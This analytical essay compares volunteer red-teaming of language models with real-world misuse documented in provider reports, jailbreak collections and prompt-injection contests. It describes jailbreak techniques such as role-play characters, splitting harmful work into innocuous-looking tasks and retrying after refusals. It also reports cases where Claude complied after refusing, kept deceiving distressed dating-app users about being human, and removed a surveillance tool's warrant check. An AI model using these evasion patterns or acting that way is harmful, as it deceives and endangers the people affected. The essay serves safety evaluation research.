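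Some of the attackers in misuse reports don't fit the usual picture of a well-resourced adversary. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political and media organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14. One criminal claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If that is true, this person was both a volunteer tester and a real adversary, at least for ordinary software.

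Anthropic's main conclusion about hacking is that AI has narrowed the gap between state groups and everyone else. In most of the hacking operations it describes, the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just giving advice. The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, but needed less time and fewer people. Humans still chose the targets and decided what to do with the proceeds. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the more autonomous attacks were not always more harmful.

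Google describes a similar trend in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series on the misuse of its Gemini models and other firms' tools. According to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), the September edition, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", reports that criminals and state-backed groups are increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. The November edition describes attackers moving beyond basic prompts to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously.

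OpenAI's reports deal more with scams and propaganda, and AI often plays a smaller part in them. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods, often using models from more than one company. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) presents seven operations. In one, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the text.

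Later cases follow the same pattern. In August, OpenAI banned Russian users who had promoted a think tank, some of whose supposed researchers say they had no connection with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). An October report describes another false front, a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently had no idea they were working for a Russian operation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the centre published was these employees' own original research, which no test of a language model could have prevented.

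The reports count different things, so their numbers can't be combined or used to compare one company's models with another's.

| Report | What it counts | Basis for inclusion | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | 832 accounts | Enough detail to classify | Risk score |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operations in seven areas of harm | Notable or novel | Access gained, data stolen, audience reached |
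| OpenAI, February 2026 | Seven operations | Recently disrupted | Views of posts, scammers' own figures |

Comparison is difficult even within one company's reports, and OpenAI warns that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably. Its main evidence on a romance scam that may have defrauded hundreds of people a month was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026), on another network in Cambodia, also gives no total for the victims' losses, because the company could not verify what the scammers wrote about those losses.

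### From misuse to a published case

A misuse has to pass through two filters before the public can read about it. The provider must detect it and then decide to publish it. Let *a(x)* again be the share of adversaries' attacks of type *x* (a given goal, method and budget). Let *d(x)* be the chance that the provider detects such an attack, and *c(x)* the chance that it publishes a case it has detected. Then

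share of published cases of type *x* = *a(x)* · *d(x)* · *c(x)* / Σ *a(y)* · *d(y)* · *c(y)*

where the sum runs over every type *y*. The published share equals the real share for every type only if *d* · *c* is the same for all of them.

The two filters can bias a report in opposite directions. In an invented example, 900 careless and 100 careful people misuse a model. The provider catches half of the careless ones but only 5 percent of the careful ones, so 5 of the 455 people caught are careful. It then publishes ten cases, four of them about careful attackers because those are more interesting. Careful attackers are then about 1 percent of those caught but 40 percent of those in the report, and a reader who has only the report can't work out that they are 10 percent of all misusers.

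Both filters operate in practice. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so its finding that most of the hacking operations were highly automated partly reflects that choice. The 832 accounts are a better sample because the researchers selected them for detail instead of novelty, but people who did little, or hid it well, would leave less detail.

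Several investigations began only after someone outside the company noticed a problem. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to another operation in Kenya. OpenAI's July investigation started with a lead from WhatsApp. These tips suggest that the companies' own detection systems miss some large operations, or at least find them late.

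Each provider also sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it, as part of a much larger effort involving hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models. A volunteer test would rightly count the refusal as a success for the safeguards, even though it apparently did not stop the campaign.

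Providers can see little of what people do with models they download and run on their own computers, because there is no account to watch or ban. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant who was probably working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped the development work done with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

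*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) offers a limited view of the market for uncensored models, which are downloadable and will answer almost anything. Researchers searched three underground forums for the names of known uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings. After filtering and checking by hand, they found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 such models. Twenty of the listings advertised ready-made applications, and in the others skilled users shared instructions for building one. The count is small, but the search could find only listings that named a model the researchers already knew, and someone who downloads a model has no need to post about it.

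The reports also lack a denominator. Guru and colleagues don't give the total number of accounts banned for cyber misuse, the number of people who tried and gave up, or the number of harmful requests that Claude refused, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Anthropic's September report does give a refusal rate, but only for one person, an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

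Misuse reports are much better for checking whether volunteers tried the kinds of attack adversaries use than for estimating how common those attacks are. If a report documents a type of attack and no volunteer tried anything similar, the test has a gap, however rare that attack may be. But if volunteers found an attack that no report mentions, adversaries may or may not be using it, since it could have gone undetected or not seemed interesting enough to publish.

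### The companies' interests

Providers have a commercial reason to persuade readers that attackers are becoming more dangerous and that the provider's own staff are catching them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes the November threat report, describes the move to autonomous attacks alongside a Google product for defending against them. Anthropic's study of the 832 accounts also describes the company's new safeguards and its programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest model.

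Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Microsoft's security researchers published a report in July 2026 on a method of theft that Anthropic describes in its account of a Russian espionage group. Journalists had exposed a surveillance vendor's product in 2023, and Anthropic found that the product's capabilities closely matched what one customer was building with Claude. Verizon's annual data breach report includes some of the results from the 832 accounts, but those results come from Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmation.

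Anthropic's reports also include admissions that reflect badly on the company. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request, then complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. These admissions make it harder to dismiss the reports as advertising, though the company still chooses what to admit.

Providers have a good argument for publishing selected examples. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use, and hopes that its cases will help other developers recognise similar patterns and give governments a clearer view of new threats. Reporting a new kind of attack serves those purposes better than reporting another ordinary phishing email, because defenders usually need to respond before an attack becomes typical.

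This is a good reason to publish unusual cases, but not to publish only those. A company could describe its most striking investigations in full and add anonymous summaries of a random sample of all the misuse it detected. The sample would still leave out undetected misuse, but it wouldn't favour striking cases, so it would give testers some idea of what ordinary detected misuse looks like.

### Evidence from cybercrime forums

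Academic researchers have instead studied what offenders write to each other. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, going back over 15 years. They describe two possible futures. In the more disruptive one, individuals buy a packaged "crime gang in a box" that automates a whole criminal business. In the milder one, chatbots make it easier for beginners to write code but leave the business of cybercrime much as it was.

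They found less change than the companies' reports or forum members' excitement about AI might suggest. Offenders used AI mainly in areas that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. In technical work, it mostly replaced copying code from websites, checking for errors and looking things up. It largely benefited people who already had skills, while beginners found little use for coding assistants.

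This is partly because sellers on these forums have long offered ready-made tools, and later complete services, to people who don't understand how they work. A beginner who wants to attack a website can rent what they need, which is easier than asking a chatbot to write a new program that may not work. Newcomers also join forums for company and status, which an AI tutor doesn't provide, so Hughes and colleagues think others have overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking.

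Most offenders who did adopt AI used ordinary commercial products rather than tools made for crime. The researchers also found encouraging signs that the products' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. This evidence is important for interpreting volunteer tests because it comes from the people safeguards are supposed to stop, including some who tried AI and were disappointed. Provider reports tend to leave out those disappointed users.

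Forum posts are also an incomplete record of misuse. Hughes and colleagues exclude organised crime groups and states, which carried out many of the operations in the provider reports. Forum users may also exaggerate or keep profitable methods to themselves. The study appeared in March 2026, while Anthropic's September report covers cases up to August. By then, according to Anthropic, anyone could download frameworks that reproduced much of the software behind the November 2025 espionage operation. Those frameworks sound closer to the "crime gang in a box" than anything the forum study found.

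Still, the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. About two thirds of the accounts in the first half of Anthropic's study were below medium risk, which fits the forum researchers' unexciting picture of 2025. The disagreement about skill may come from the samples. Anthropic counted people who had used Claude enough to leave a record, and novices among them could do surprisingly dangerous things. Hughes and colleagues studied a much broader community, in which many novices never reached that level of use.

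The victim of a fraud or a break-in usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one or how many times it refused. This limits what AI incident databases can show about how attackers use models, even though the databases start from reported harm and don't depend on one provider.

Most plausibly, many offenders get modest help from AI and far fewer get a great deal. A volunteer test meant to represent the typical offender should then include many people who ask a few plain questions and return to their old tools when a model refuses. A test of the worst case needs attackers more like those in Anthropic's September report, even if such attackers are rare. No published source gives the right proportions for combining the two groups.

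## How far do volunteers' attacks overlap with those seen in the wild?

Measuring the overlap directly would require attacks by both volunteers and real adversaries on the same model, from the same period, sorted by one classification scheme. No published study seems to meet these conditions. The closest evidence comes from studies of prompts that people shared online or typed into public chatbots.

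### Requirements for a direct comparison

"The same model" has to mean the same version, because jailbreaks can be surprisingly specific. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of training data. Models trained on the same collection differed only in a random seed, which set their starting values and the order of the data. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models.

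When two models were trained on the same data from different seeds, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was best for both in only 27 percent of pairs. For two copies that differed only in the order of their safety training, the figure was 67 percent. Two identical groups of attackers could therefore settle on different jailbreaks just because they were attacking different models.

Broader comparisons are less affected. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 percent less often on a model trained with a different random seed. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, whether or not it would have helped anyone do harm.

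The date when attacks are collected matters because developers keep fixing weaknesses. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 percent of the jailbreaks they tested worked less than a tenth of the time. Changing 10 percent of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from about 48 to 86 percent. Attacks collected in October of that year could therefore differ from those collected in December even if the attackers and their aims had stayed the same.

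Researchers also classify attacks differently, which makes volunteers' attacks harder to compare with those seen in the wild. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from a volunteer red-teaming challenge by technique. The most common technique on its own was to place the request in a harmless-looking context. Thirty-six participants used it, and it was the only technique that worked at least once in all nine tasks. Yu and colleagues sorted their 448 jailbreaks from Reddit, GitHub and blogs using their own categories.

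The amount of overlap found can depend on how finely attacks are categorized. Dziemian and colleagues first sorted the strategies in their prompt injection contest into nearly 1,000 groups, then reduced these to 27. Almost any two sets of attackers will overlap a good deal on the 27 broad strategies, but they might share far fewer of the narrow ones.

Real adversaries' attacks are the hardest data to get. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found the benchmarks very different from the queries. But this shows little about adversaries, since good test attacks should differ from ordinary use.

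Developers can best compare volunteers' attacks with those seen in the wild. Gray Swan gave each participating company the contest attacks on its own models, and the companies can also examine the accounts they ban. A company could classify both sets of attacks using the same categories and publish only the totals.

### Jailbreaks shared online

Shen and colleagues made the best-known early collection of jailbreaks from the wild. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The models studied are long out of date, but the study is still useful for understanding how jailbreaks spread.

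Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days, and the most productive account shared 36 over about eight months. Grouping the jailbreaks by similarity of wording produced 131 families. Most were small and short-lived, but 11 larger ones each spread across an average of seven sources.

The earliest and most widespread family of attacks asked ChatGPT to play a character who didn't have to follow the rules. Anthropic's crowdworkers had missed this kind of role-play in 2022, and within months hobbyists were spreading it online. This is only suggestive because the models were different, but it is a rare case where what a volunteer test missed can be compared with what people did soon afterwards.

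Overlap between volunteers' attacks and those seen in the wild can be misleading, because volunteers read the same forums as real adversaries. Most of the self-described experts in the fake news study by Yu and colleagues imitated jailbreaks already in circulation. If a contest entrant and a fraudster both copy a popular post, their attacks will match, but this doesn't show that the entrant would have found attacks the fraudster invented.

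### Tactics in ordinary conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for jailbreaks in conversations between public chatbots and ordinary users who had not been asked to attack them. The researchers took single exchanges flagged by an automatic filter and kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search the rest for these tactics and new ones. They did the same with several existing sets of attacks, including a sample from Anthropic's crowdwork.

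| Source of the prompts | Prompts examined | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users' conversations | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Online jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| Anthropic's crowdwork | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |

The ordinary users' 16,854 prompts contained 5,688 distinct tactics, compared with 66 in the crowdworkers' 500 prompts. That is 86 times as many tactics from about 34 times as many prompts, so sample size doesn't explain the whole gap. The number of distinct tactics normally grows more slowly than the number of prompts, so a random 500 of the ordinary users' prompts should contain at least about 169 (500 × 5,688 / 16,854), more than twice the crowdworkers' total.

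Filtering may explain much of the rest. The researchers chose the ordinary users' prompts because they got past a model's safety training, but describe no such selection for the crowdworkers' attacks. The crowdworkers also attacked older models, on which a plain request may often have been enough.

The tactics vary a lot in seriousness. The original 35 include asking politely and asking for step-by-step instructions, which many people do without wanting to get past a safeguard. *WildTeaming at Scale* is good evidence that volunteers' attacks can be narrower in range than what people type in everyday use, but we can't learn from it how many of the missing tactics would have mattered to a criminal.

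### DEF CON volunteers and ordinary users

A later study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), comes closest to comparing volunteers directly with the public. It combined over 2.2 million conversations, including about 78,000 from red-teaming events at DEF CON in two successive years and nearly two million from the same two collections of public chatbot conversations that *WildTeaming at Scale* used. The researchers applied 12 measures of complexity to a sample of about 104,000 conversations, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was.

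In 94 percent of the comparisons between sources, the differences were small or negligible. The largest were between the two DEF CON events, where a random conversation from one event would be longer than a random conversation from the other about 72 percent of the time. Two groups of volunteers at the same conference could therefore differ more from each other than volunteers typically differed from the public.

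This result is limited evidence of overlap, because two attacks can be equally long and wordy while exploiting different weaknesses. The events also used different models from the public services, and at different times. Most of the DEF CON conversations that the researchers read were not jailbreak attempts. Some were general knowledge questions, perhaps asked in preparation for an attack.

Creo and colleagues also found that jailbreaks were barely more complex than normal conversations, and suggest that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become. The data support only the narrower conclusion that people in these public collections rarely wrote anything more complex. Someone who splits a harmful project into a series of dull technical questions, as the Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's report did, would score as simple on all 12 measures.

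### What a prompt reveals about its author

A prompt found in the wild usually doesn't reveal why someone typed it. A fraudster, a bored student and a security researcher could all use the same jailbreak. Studies therefore use some visible sign in place of intent. Shen and colleagues relied largely on the labels that users gave their own posts, then called the accounts that posted jailbreaks "adversarial". Creo and colleagues explicitly set intent aside and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic. That rule would include conversations in which the user and the chatbot merely swear at each other, and it might miss a polite request for help with a poison.

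Many shared jailbreaks do not reveal a goal. *JailbreakChat*, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, collected general-purpose jailbreaks to which users could attach any harmful request. Visitors voted for the ones that worked, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the votes as a sign of each jailbreak's success over time. That is reasonable, but the votes could all come from people who tried a jailbreak once for fun.

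Some collections contain a lot of play. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has 609 test prompts built from conversations that users had with a Korean social chatbot and posted on a forum. The users were testing the chatbot, playing games with it, or trying to "tame" it or draw it into sexual conversation. A developer may want to prevent some of this, but it is very different from the hacking and fraud in the misuse reports.

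Secrecy is a better sign of serious intent, though still a weak one. To avoid detection, some of the Discord users in the study by Shen and colleagues asked others not to post their jailbreaks on public platforms. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A criminal would want this secrecy, but so would a hobbyist who didn't want OpenAI to fix a favourite jailbreak.

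Inie and colleagues found their enthusiasts on forums where people share jailbreaks, so comparing contest attacks with forum jailbreaks may largely mean comparing hobbyists with other hobbyists. Many real adversaries never appear in a collection of jailbreaks because they don't need to jailbreak the model. A scammer, for example, can use a persuasive sales email that the model would write for anyone.

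### Attacks that carry over to other models

The prompt injection contest provides another kind of evidence about coverage. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of its successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these against all 13 models in the contest and two others to see whether an attack that beat one model would beat the rest.

Forty-four of the attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest. Against the other models, these worked 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the target. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 25 to 64 percent of the time against other vulnerable models, but only 1 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never against Opus 4.5.

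The success rates for the 44 attacks are higher than they may seem, because many attacks failed even when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on. But the sample is small, and even if all 44 attacks were independent, a rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Entrants could also test an attack on an easy model before trying it on a hard one. Some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may therefore have already worked on an easier model, which would make transfer look more common than it is for attacks in general. Still, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern in the 2025 contest, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

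A weakness that volunteers find in a strong model probably also exists in many weaker models they never tested, which is fairly good news for coverage. An organiser who can test only one model would learn more from attacks on a strong one, because knowing which tricks work on a weak model is little help in predicting what will work on stronger ones.

The test doesn't show whether real attackers would find the same weaknesses. The researchers changed the models but kept the attackers the same, so all 2,679 attacks came from contest entrants pursuing goals the organisers had set. Adversaries who practise on any of these models could well find the same weaknesses, since so many models share them. They could also find one that all the entrants missed, and if it carries over as easily as the 44 did, it would affect many models.

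### Estimating how many weaknesses remain unseen

If a company compared the weaknesses found by volunteers with those found by real attackers, it could use the overlap to estimate how many neither group had found. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If 40 percent of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of all the fish.

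Suppose that volunteers find 40 weaknesses in a model, misuse investigators find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented, as no published study seems to provide real ones.) Volunteers found 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40 percent. If they also found 40 percent of all the weaknesses, the total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of weaknesses on both. The two groups together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

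The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a weakness's chance of being on the other. This fails if some weaknesses are easy for everybody to find. Suppose the model has 200 weaknesses, 40 easy and 160 hard. Volunteers find 24 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, while investigators find 18 easy and 12 hard. If the groups search independently within each type, we would expect them to share 24 × 18 / 40 = 10.8 easy weaknesses and 16 × 12 / 160 = 1.2 hard ones, or 12 in all. The company would see the same three numbers as before (40, 30 and 12) and estimate 42 unseen weaknesses when there are really 142.

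The opposite error occurs when the groups search in different places. Suppose the model has only 70 weaknesses, 35 in its chat assistant and 35 in its coding tools. Volunteers find 30 in chat and 10 in coding, while investigators find 6 in chat and 24 in coding. The expected overlap is again 12 (30 × 6 / 35 + 10 × 24 / 35).

| | Independent searches | Both find the easy weaknesses | Searches in different places |
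|---|---|---|---|
| Found by volunteers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Found by investigators | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True total | 100 | 200 | 70 |
| Truly unseen | 42 | 142 | 12 |

Both errors seem likely with language models. The estimate would be too low if volunteers and adversaries copied the same public jailbreaks, or if the careless attackers whom investigators catch most easily also used the most obvious methods, as they may. It would be too high if volunteers tested mainly what organisers assigned them, while the misuse reports contained many cases of malware, surveillance and propaganda. A company could reduce the second error by making a separate estimate for each product or type of harm, although each would then rest on a smaller overlap. Even with 12 shared weaknesses, chance affects the result a good deal. An overlap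 of 9 would have given a total of 133, and an overlap of 15 would have given 80.

The company would also have to decide when two attacks exploit the same weakness. Broad categories would produce more matches between the lists and a low estimate of the weaknesses left to find, while narrow categories would produce fewer matches and a much higher estimate. If neither group tested the model's voice interface, for example, the estimate would leave out every weakness there.

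## Which attacker goals do volunteer tests miss?

Volunteer testers mostly try to elicit a single forbidden answer or action that a judge can recognise. Many real adversaries pursue larger goals through hundreds of requests that each look acceptable. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. The manager's own briefings described the work as a way round European trade controls, and the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic found such activity hard to identify because each request seemed "individually mundane".

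### One reply at a time

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the software that judged the replies to determine what was harmful.

The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two older Meta models. The success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies and split on the other 112. They disagreed more often about the replies that a human annotator considered harmful, splitting on 39 of those 48.

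Some of the judges counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, while others counted only output that could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state which standard they use. This would make success rates easier to compare, but it wouldn't help with the procurement manager, because every judge in the experiment assessed one reply at a time.

Bayes' rule shows the limits of judging this way. Let *x* be the text of one exchange. Then

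odds of a harmful purpose after reading *x* = odds before × *P*(*x* | harmful purpose) / *P*(*x* | honest purpose)

If honest and harmful users would produce the same text equally often, the ratio of those two frequencies is 1, and reading the text doesn't help a judge tell which kind of user wrote it. A more capable judge would do no better, because the exchange doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

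### Harm that no single exchange reveals

The clearest example is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China, which advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude ran the personas and handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio profited when they kept talking.

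About one profile in four belonged to a real person. According to CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026), the studio hired these people mainly for video calls. They helped convince users that the apps were genuine.

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, where people who flirt with an artificial character have agreed to do so. The dating-app users had not agreed to this, because they were misled by advertisements that Claude could not see. Anthropic concludes that the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange".

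This is slightly overstated. The instructions also told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest companion app might do the same to preserve the illusion, so the instructions don't prove deceit, but they should have raised some suspicion. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

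A volunteer could play a lonely user who sincerely asks whether they're talking to a real person, and a judge could count it as a failure if the model denied being an AI. A failure would show that the model will deceive someone about being human, but it wouldn't reveal that a company was charging thousands of people for the deception.

Tests of the other models the studio used would reveal even less, because legitimate apps use models for the same jobs. One model suggested replies for the human workers to send, and another produced profile pictures.

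### Dual-use work by qualified people

Three of the five biology cases in Anthropic's report involved dual-use scientific work, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's filters mostly let this work through. In one case, a user drafted a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was benign, but Anthropic judged that the findings could be just as useful to someone with the opposite aim.

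In another case, a researcher in a state-supported programme studied venoms with the declared goal of developing medicines. In a third, a researcher worked on toxins, also largely for declared medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of the substances vague in progress reports.

The filters were working as designed. Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were qualified and working on something else. The two other biology cases were closer to what the filters cover. In one, the filters blocked the initial requests, and in the other they limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. A volunteer test could therefore measure the filters accurately and still give no warning of the venom or toxin work.

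Suppose 200 qualified scientists ask a model to write the same grant application, and two of them work for a weapons programme. A filter that examines only the request must either block all 200 or help the two. A volunteer with a biology degree could obtain the same application, but a judge would have no good reason to count it as a successful attack.

These scientists may not have been adversaries. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve. The company found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's threat intelligence lead, called one of the biology cases "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude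 was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Users may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors hadn't told them the programme's goal. A filter that could read each user's intentions would have let most of these researchers through.

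### Surveillance, influence operations and weapons software

Institutions can use a model to do more of the work their staff already do. The Next Web reports Klein's view that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

One part of the phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, mentioned earlier, writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. According to Anthropic, the consultant who built the system with Claude asked for this part's warrant requirement to be removed, and the finished version no longer had one.

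Removing a check from a program is a routine edit, but it mattered here because Malian law requires a court order for some of the records, and human rights monitors have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Someone judging the edit would need to know both facts to recognise it as a serious failure. Claude is better at refusing when the purpose is explicit. In a separate Iranian case, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software.

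In the influence case, a French digital advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fake news websites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying.

The deception lay in the invented journalists and the pretence that the sites were independent. People often ask chatbots to rewrite articles, and a political slant is not necessarily deceptive. On one day in September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A judge who reads one article can't see this coordination, which an investigator can find by comparing the sites.

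In the weapons case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. They ran several copies of Claude at once with separate jobs, such as writing code, doing research and reviewing the results. They hid the purpose of the software and split the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. After a test launch that apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

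The Malian system went into use, the rocket apparently failed, and most of the fake news articles attracted little attention. An organiser adding institutional goals to a test should therefore consider how much harm each could cause as well as how easily it gets past a filter.

### Why volunteers seldom pursue these goals

Volunteer tests miss some attacker goals for reasons that reflect well on the volunteers. A developer can permit people to attack its model, but not to deceive thousands of strangers or help a security service track journalists. Organisers can invent victims, but testers can't draw them into weeks of expensive conversation as attackers can with real people.

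Volunteers also rarely have a project of their own. The consultant in Mali had a client and a system to finish, and the group in Yemen had a rocket whose failure gave them new questions. A volunteer who tests a chatbot for an afternoon has little reason to request hundreds of small corrections to a program that nobody will use.

Lack of expertise is another obstacle. According to Anthropic, the people who developed weapons software already understood the hardware and had access to it. Most crowdworkers and judges lack that knowledge and access. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether code would work, yet accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

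Even a volunteer with the necessary skills and a realistic project could earn no points for it. In Singapore's 2026 contest, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), by IMDA, the government agency that organised the contest, defines success as obtaining a valid "flag", a piece of secret text planted in the app. That definition doesn't suit a project such as building a surveillance system, because no planted text marks the point at which the system becomes oppressive.

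An earlier Singapore exercise, in late 2024, rewarded testers for succeeding with a single prompt. The organisers wanted to turn the results into automated tests, and single prompts are easier to reuse than long conversations. They also rewarded breadth, depth and variety, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Still, a scoring system that favours short attacks gives testers a reason to avoid goals that take weeks.

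### Failures of policy and account checks

Supporters of volunteer testing can fairly reply that a test of refusals was never meant to measure most of this. The dating apps broke promises they had made to customers in their advertising, and the venom research passed through filters that Anthropic had deliberately left permissive. In both cases, the important decisions were about who could use the model and for what.

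Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from the biology cases. It argues that filters should guard the most dangerous content, while access to advanced dual-use help should depend on evidence about the user and their institution. It also says providers should keep enough data to notice misuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, sees gaps outside the company, in the rules on AI safety, DNA screening and risky research, which a jailbreak contest can't find.

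Account checks can catch attackers that a filter on single requests misses, because weak evidence adds up across requests. In a hypothetical example, a filter flags 1 percent of an honest engineer's requests and 3 percent of a weapons developer's, with each request independent of the others.

| | Honest account | Harmful account |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flags in 10 requests | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected flags in 1,000 requests | 10 | 30 |
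| Chance of at least 20 flags in 1,000 requests | About 0.3% | About 98% |

The two accounts are hard to tell apart after ten requests but look quite different after 1,000. Even then, the provider would have to investigate flagged accounts rather than ban them automatically. If one account in 1,000 were harmful, a threshold of 20 flags would pick out about three honest accounts for every harmful one. The method also works less well when an adversary spreads the work over many accounts, as the dating-app studio did with its many throwaway organisations. A volunteer who sends ten messages from an account set up for testing doesn't test this kind of detection or an adversary's ability to evade it.

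The supporters' reply is convincing for the dating apps and the venom research, but less so for the rocket software. The defence there relied partly on refusals, which stopped only some of the requests. Anthropic has since introduced new filters for weapons development, so it evidently doesn't think account checks alone are enough.

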